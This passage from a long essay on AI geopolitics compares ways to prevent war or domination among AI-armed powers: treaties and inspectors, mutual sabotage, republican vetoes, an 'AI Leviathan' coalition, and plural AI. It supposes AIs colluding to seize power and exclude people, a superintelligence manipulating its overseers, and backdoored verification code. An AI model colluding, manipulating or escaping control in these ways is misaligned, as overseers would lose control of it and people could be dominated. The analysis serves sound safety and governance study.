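| A and B form a union in which B has a veto | 0 | 0.4 | Yes |

The first column distinguishes only the war from the other outcomes. The column for what B keeps also distinguishes the surrender. Neither separates a generous dictator from an agreement between equals. The last column does, and the difference matters because a dictator can change his mind. The union does as well as the split between independent powers, so the measure does not penalise a world order just for being single.

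Combining the columns into one number would reintroduce hidden judgements. Multiplying the two sides' shares, for instance, gives the dictator the same score as the 60–40 split, 0.24, and always ranks an equal split above any other. It does rank the 60–40 split above the war (0.15) and the surrender (0), which looks sensible.

We need a sensible benchmark for what B keeps. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* explains a result by DiGiovanni and colleagues that could provide one. If agents are sufficiently transparent to one another, there are strategies that, if all of them adopt them, guarantee each at least as much as the possible deal it likes least. Suppose war would leave each side with 10 out of 100, and the possible deals are 70–30 and 30–70. Each side could then be sure of at least 30, even if they never agreed on a deal. The guarantee does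 little for a party so weak that its worst possible deal leaves it with almost nothing, so the benchmark should not depend entirely on what the strong are willing to offer.

The right to refuse is harder to score. A small state should not score higher for refusing to let inspectors into a laboratory full of engineered viruses. The measure would have to distinguish between refusing to give up what is one's own and refusing to stop endangering others, and people will disagree about where to draw that line. It should also not count a formal veto that B can use only as long as A allows it, as would be the case if A controlled the AI systems that enforce the union's rules.

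The measure slightly favours a world with many powers, because a country that can resist on its own passes the test easily, while a member of a union has to show that its protection is real. Someone who would trust a benevolent hegemon might call this a bias. The separate columns at least let them see where it comes from and give the last column less weight.

Researchers could try the measure in their existing experiments. In the shared lake, they could give one agent a much larger boat, record every agent's catch, and check whether an agent that votes against a plan can still fish afterwards. They could then add a newcomer who took no part in the agreement. A plan that saved the lake by leaving the newcomer with too few fish would still have a perfect survival rate, but the catch records would show how little the newcomer caught.

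## Can war between AI systems be prevented without a dominant power?

Better ways of bargaining help only powers that are willing to use them. A world with several powers also needs protection against those that aren't, and researchers have proposed arrangements that might provide it.

### Three ways out of ruinous competition

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi considers a wider danger than war, that competition could push the world into a future almost nobody would have chosen. He thinks this happened with farming. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but farming supported more people on the same land, so farmers tended to win fights over territory. After thousands of years nearly everyone farmed, though nobody had chosen this for humanity. Governments that hand their armies over to AI because their rivals are doing so could lose control of events in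 a similar way.

Assadi describes three conditions that could prevent such a future. A world government could ban harmful practices that give an advantage to whoever adopts them. Several powers could also coordinate closely enough to enforce a ban among themselves. If defense were much easier than attack, a ban would be unnecessary, because a community that nobody can conquer can ignore its competitors.

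If people can choose their future only with a world government, successful coordination or strong enough defence, the risk of an unchosen future is at least the chance that all three are missing. Assadi gives no figures, but suppose there is an 80% chance that no world government forms, a 70% chance that coordination then fails too, and a 70% chance that defence is then too weak as well. The risk would be at least 39%. To be confident that people will choose their future, one has to be very confident about at least one of the conditions.

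Defence and coordination would both leave several powers in place. Some hunter-gatherers on remote islands kept their way of life for thousands of years because no farmers could reach them. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, yet its nuclear weapons and the artillery within range of Seoul make it very dangerous to attack. But a defensive technology can make conquest easier. Assadi notes that if every country could shoot down nuclear missiles, the one with the best conventional army might be able to conquer the rest.

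His example of coordination is the fishing community of Alanya in Turkey, which the political economist Elinor Ostrom made famous. In the 1970s the fishers limited the number of licences and divided the water into numbered spots. Each fisher drew lots for a starting spot and moved one along every day, so everyone got a turn at the best ones. They needed no outside police, presumably because a fisher who found a boat in his spot knew at once who had cheated. Governments that agreed to limit AI without outside police would need to detect cheating almost as easily.

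### Treaties and inspectors

An AI treaty might limit the computing power used to train any single system and let each side check that the others comply. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest ways to confirm where advanced chips are, and propose AI systems that could help inspect data centres.

Governments find inspection hard to accept when it reveals too much. The United States, for example, would struggle to prove that its nuclear forces could survive an attack without giving away how to destroy them. Assadi hopes cryptography will help. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else, so a government might one day prove it had kept to a limit without showing its rivals what it had built.

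Inspectors also have to trust their tools. In the Underhanded C Contest, programmers compete to hide malicious behaviour in code that looks innocent. The 2015 contest was based on an imaginary disarmament treaty, under which a detector would compare each object a country handed over with a real warhead and give only a "yes" or "no" result. The winning program worked correctly in tests but could accept an object containing very little nuclear material. A country using it could have claimed credit for destroying warheads it had kept.

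Assadi uses this case to question "treaty bots", robots that rival powers would build together to enforce an agreement automatically. Each side would have to be sure the other had not hidden a trick in the design. A programming language that allows mathematical proofs about a program's behaviour might have exposed the winning entry, but the two sides could still misunderstand what they had proved.

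Catching cheats achieves little unless they are penalised. Jon Hovi and his colleagues proposed that countries joining an environmental treaty should deposit large sums in advance and lose them if they broke the rules, and Assadi suggests that peace treaties could do the same. If cheating is worth 100 to a country and inspectors catch it half the time, the deposit must exceed 200. But if cheating could make the country dominant, no deposit would be large enough, and once dominant the country could take its money back.

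Reputation has the same weakness. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a rival if the United States gained from it. Other governments can usually punish a country that cheats by refusing to deal with it later, but that would not deter a country that no longer needed them. Treaties are therefore most likely to work while nobody is close to a decisive advantage.

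### Peace by threat of sabotage

Rivals who do not trust each other enough for a treaty might still deter each other. Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to sabotage any government's attempt to gain sole control of superintelligence. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A rival might first interfere with training in secret, then launch open cyberattacks, and bomb the data centres as a last resort.

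The arrangement is meant to stop anyone from becoming dominant. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says it can be stable only if each side can see and sabotage the others' work. Its precedents include American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, American attacks on North Korea's, and Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's. None of these targets had nuclear weapons when the sabotage began, except possibly North Korea, and Germany was already at war. These cases show that sabotage can delay a project, but they are poor evidence of what China or the United States would do if the other attacked its data centres.

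In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list several conditions that make nuclear deterrence reliable but are missing for AI. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, whereas AI improves in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. A country under nuclear attack usually knows who is attacking. It can also be confident of hitting back, but a government that destroys a rival's data centre may find that the rival has trained its system somewhere else. A threat of sabotage may not be believable either. In 2018 the United States suggested that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and China might rather risk American dominance than a nuclear response.

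In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that their critics are wrong to compare sabotage with nuclear deterrence. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, while sabotage would stop a project before it succeeded. Sabotage therefore needs no forces that can survive a first strike, and it could deter even if nobody knew who was responsible. They also propose fully automated AI research as a red line, meaning large numbers of AI systems designing their successors without people. They expect that stage to last months or years before it produces superintelligence, which would give rivals time to act, but if it took only days, the red line would come too late.

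Iskander Rehman and his colleagues at RAND also object that a government that stops its project to avoid sabotage loses the project, which is about all it would lose to sabotage. Suppose dominance is worth 100 to a government, the project costs 5, and sabotage works 90% of the time. On average, racing brings in 10 and costs 5, so the government races. To deter it, sabotage would have to succeed more than 95% of the time or do further harm. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would be useful even if it failed to deter, because the racing government would have to spend money on protection and would reveal its intentions if it refused to stop after repeated warnings.

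The threat could also start a war by mistake. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives the example of China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service while American officials conclude that it is racing ahead. Progress can also go unnoticed. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a strong model that it had built for far less money than its American competitors had spent on theirs.

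Even good intelligence would produce many false alarms. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that a rival is secretly making a bid for dominance. Spies detect 90% of real bids, but they also raise the alarm in 10% of years without a bid. About two-thirds of the alarms would then be false. A careful government would look for more evidence before acting, but would have less time to do so if AI was improving quickly.

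Supporters and critics also disagree about whether data centres should be easy to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to avoid fortifying them in ways that would alarm rivals, because a project that nobody can sabotage looks like a bid for dominance. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND points out that nuclear peace relied on each side knowing that its forces would survive an attack. He therefore wants governments to hide, scatter and harden their AI systems while promising not to strike first.

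Mazarr's advice suits the gradual, uneven progress he expects, in which no country becomes dominant in a single moment. If progress is sudden, the same fortifications would protect whoever was about to take over. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, warn that if AI projects became resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, missiles would be the only threat left. Rivals would then have to choose between bombing a nuclear power and letting it win.

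Mutual sabotage is a better plan for preventing dominance than for preventing war. Hendrycks and Khoja would say that governments will be tempted to sabotage one another anyway, and that clear warnings and regular talks are safer than panic. They see mutual sabotage as a temporary arrangement that would give wary governments a reason to accept inspections.

### Dividing power so that nobody can rule

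In *Bounding Power*, the political scientist Daniel Deudney draws on the republican tradition, which seeks safety by dividing power. He argues that people are in danger both when nothing restrains violence and when a single ruler controls it. He calls the alternative "negarchy", an order in which the members bind one another so that none can attack or dominate the rest.

The tradition goes back at least to the Greek historian Polybius. *The Enlightened Absolutists* recounts that he thought the Roman Republic was stable because its consuls, senate and popular assemblies could each block the others. But within about a century of his death, an emperor ruled Rome.

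Deudney's main example is the United States before the Civil War. The states kept their own militias and the federal government had only a small army, but the states had given up the right to fight one another or make their own treaties. This arrangement kept the peace between them for about seventy years without a dominant power. It failed when eleven states tried to leave, and the war that followed killed more than 600,000 people.

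In 2024 Deudney and Devanshu Singh applied republican constitutional ideas to controlling superintelligence. One application would be to ensure that no government, company or official could run such a system alone. Several countries might each hold part of the key needed to operate it, so that using it for conquest would require all of them to agree. Kant wanted a federation of free states for similar reasons.

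AI makes this kind of order harder to maintain in two ways. First, a member that stole a complete copy of a shared AI system would no longer need the other members' parts of the key, whereas Virginia could not have copied New York's militia. Second, the restraints depend on the members being a match for whatever they restrain. Roman senators could resist a consul because he was human, but a committee might not notice a superintelligence manipulating its members.

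### A coalition of AIs as police

Other AIs might be able to restrain a powerful AI that people could not. In 2023 Hendrycks argued that natural selection would favour selfish AI systems, because those that gained influence and copied themselves would spread. One remedy he proposed was an "AI Leviathan", a coalition of cooperative AIs that would police the rest. The name comes from Hobbes, but unlike his sovereign, the coalition would have many members, none of which would need to be strong enough to rule alone.

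The coalition has to stay stronger than everyone it polices, even if some members change sides. If it holds 60% of all AI power and members with 10% join the opposition, the two sides are level. A coalition with 80% could lose members with almost 30% and still be stronger. But the larger share that protects it against betrayal also leaves outsiders less able to resist if it behaves badly.

A coalition of AI systems might exclude people. Its members would be good at cooperating with one another, which is what they would need to seize power together. Having different developers build them and different countries own them could make a plot less likely, but it would also make the members more likely to fall out. The coalition could keep the peace among AIs for as long as it lasted, but people would be safe only if they could still switch its members off.

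### AI for everyone

The technologist and novelist Ramez Naam thinks safety should come from giving powerful AI to as many people as possible. *Two AI Futures to Choose From* (Naam, 2026) contrasts a world under one supposedly perfect AI with a messy, plural one. Naam, whose family had lived under a dictatorship in Egypt, expects accidents and misuse in the plural world but thinks they would be less terrible than giving anyone too much power, which he blames for some of the worst catastrophes of the twentieth century.

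Part of his case is that AI is not a natural monopoly, because users can easily switch to a competitor's model, whereas operating systems lock them in. In the interview *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (2026), he says that competition between several companies already lowers the risk, and that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lower it further. He wants people to use AIs to check one another's AIs, and defenders of hospitals or power grids to have tools as good as their attackers'.

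A reader who commented on the essay objected that diversity isn't automatically good, giving the example of a world with a diversity of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. If a billion people had an AI that could help them make a deadly pathogen, and one in ten million of them wanted to, there would be a hundred attempts. Even if defenders stopped 99% of them, one would succeed on average. Naam accepts that every technology has done damage, but he says he would change his mind if he believed that a single AI model could pose a serious risk of extinction. Much of his disagreement with supporters of central control is therefore a factual one about how much harm one system could do before others stopped it.

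His proposal also addresses tyranny more than war between states. Two countries whose citizens all had excellent AI could still fight over Taiwan. Wide access would make it harder for either government to keep its people ignorant, which might make some wars less popular, but it would not solve the commitment problems that lead governments into war.

### Could many AIs stay in balance?

Both a police coalition and Naam's plural world would collapse if one AI could become stronger than all the others combined. That depends on how far behind its rivals are and how fast AI is improving. Suppose four rivals are each three months behind the leader. If the power of AI systems doubles once a year, each rival is about 84% as strong as the leader, and together they are more than three times as strong. If it doubles every month, each rival has an eighth of the leader's strength, and together they have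 half. Four rivals can together match a leader if each is less than two doublings behind, and sixteen can if each is less than four doublings behind.

Slow improvement favours a balance of power. AI systems can write better training methods quickly, but training a new model still takes months, and factories and power stations take longer to build. If each improvement is also harder to find than the last, the leader slows down first and the others catch up.

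The arithmetic holds only if the rivals can join forces in time. Human players often do this in multiplayer strategy games, because they can see who is winning and know what will happen if they do nothing. Rival AIs would also have to trust one another, since each might hope to let the others do the fighting. The leader could also disable them one at a time by cyberattack before they organised. Good computer security makes that harder, but it would also protect a hostile AI from a friendly one trying to stop it.

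Even if a balance of power held on Earth, it could fail in space. An AI that could stop its rivals from launching spacecraft might claim almost all the resources beyond Earth without defeating them on Earth.

A lasting balance does not guarantee peace either. The players in those games often end up in two evenly matched blocs that fight until the game ends. AIs that nobody can eliminate still need a reason to prefer coexistence to fighting.

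### When sharing is cheaper than fighting

The engineer Eric Drexler thinks AI could give rivals a reason not to fight by making everyone enormously richer. A fair share of the gains would then be worth nearly as much as the whole, so nobody would need to risk a war to get the rest.

Logarithmic utility, in which each doubling of someone's wealth adds the same amount to their wellbeing, is a simple way to express this. Suppose two powers each hold half of an economy of size 1, and AI makes the economy 1,000 times larger. A power that keeps its half goes from 0.5 to 500, which is about ten doublings. Taking the other half would bring it to 1,000, which is one more doubling. Peaceful sharing therefore brings each power about ten times as much benefit as then taking the other half would.

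The table shows how sure of victory a power would need to be before it preferred war, assuming the winner gets everything and the war itself costs nothing. It compares a loser left with a hundredth of today's economy, however rich the winner becomes, with one left with a hundredth of the new, larger economy.

| Size of the economy | Chance of winning needed if the loser keeps 1% of today's economy | Chance needed if the loser keeps 1% of the new economy |
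|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 85% |
| 1,000 | 94% | 85% |
| 1,000,000 | 96% | 85% |

Growth makes war less attractive only in the middle column, where the loser doesn't share in it. If even the loser would become rich, the larger economy makes no difference. Growth also doesn't deter a power that is almost certain to win, since a power with a 99% chance of winning would still fight in every case. Drexler's argument is therefore strongest between rough equals and offers little protection against a power with a decisive lead. The table leaves out the costs of war, which would make fighting less attractive to everyone.

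The figures also depend on how much the parties care about getting more. If wellbeing rose in direct proportion to wealth, a power would fight whenever it thought it had slightly more than an even chance of winning, whatever the size of the economy. Assadi points out that the logarithmic pattern describes the psychology of people today, and that future decision-makers might not share it. An AI that wanted to fill as many galaxies as possible with copies of itself would want the second half of them as much as the first.

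Wealth also makes a neighbour more tempting to rob. The researcher Ben Garfinkel, whom Assadi quotes, thinks people lose interest in more wealth fast enough for peace to prevail despite this temptation. But governments also fight over status, security and holy places, which do not become more plentiful as the economy grows. Rendall and colleagues accept that abundance might remove scarcity as a cause of conflict, but add that uneven growth has long caused wars. A country can become ten times richer in a decade and still fear a neighbour that has become a hundred times richer.

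### Is the enforcer a dominant power by another name?

All these arrangements face the objection that anything strong enough to keep the peace between great powers is itself a singleton. Assadi admits that the line between a world government and strong coordination is blurred. He is unsure, for example, whether the United States was one state or several under the Articles of Confederation, the loose constitution it had from 1781 to 1789.

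Like an arms treaty, an agency that only inspected data centres would fall short of Bostrom's definition. But if AI came to run the economy, the army and the police, an agency that decided which AI systems could operate might control everything else.

It is better to judge an enforcer by who can block it, who can leave, and who can remove it. The table gives the likely answers, though each depends on details the proposals don't specify.

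| Arrangement | Who can block the enforcer? | Can a member leave? | Who can remove the enforcer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty with inspections | Any member, by keeping inspectors out | Usually, after giving notice | The members, by ending the treaty |
| Mutual sabotage | Only a power able to defend itself | No, because the threats continue | Nobody |
| Republican union | Members with a veto | Only if the rules allow it | The members, while they control the system |
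| AI Leviathan | The AIs in the coalition | Perhaps, but it would still police them | People, if they keep an off-switch |

Mutual sabotage protects weaker countries less than one might expect of an arrangement with no central authority. The great powers could still sabotage the AI project of a country too weak to sabotage anyone, and that country would have no say. If two strong powers agreed to sabotage everyone else's projects, they would jointly rule the rest of the world.

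Vetoes can also block justified action. Suppose five members must all approve any action against a country that breaks the peace, and each independently objects by mistake 10% of the time. They would act in only 59% of the cases where they should. If four votes were enough, they would act in 92%, and any two members could still block an abuse together. A guilty member also couldn't block action against itself alone, whereas each permanent member of the United Nations Security Council can do so today.

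The ability to leave protects ordinary people as well as governments. *Some Economics of Artificial Super Intelligence* uses a simple model to argue that a greedy superintelligence would take less from people who could move to a rival AI. If there were no rival, people would have to rely on the AI's interest in keeping them productive. That interest would give them little protection if machines could do all the work, because the AI would then lose nothing by getting rid of them.

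But a right to leave can undo the peace an arrangement was meant to keep. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member withdraw with three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. The American states had no agreed way to leave the Union, and the Southern states' attempt to secede led to war. Britain left the European Union peacefully, but the process took more than three years, and neither side feared that the other would attack.

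A union that controlled a joint AI system could combine these lessons by letting any member leave after a long notice period. During that period, inspectors would check that the member was not building a rival system or taking a copy of the joint one, so that it would regain its independence without getting a head start in a war. The other members would have to leave the departing country enough computing power and weapons to defend itself against them.
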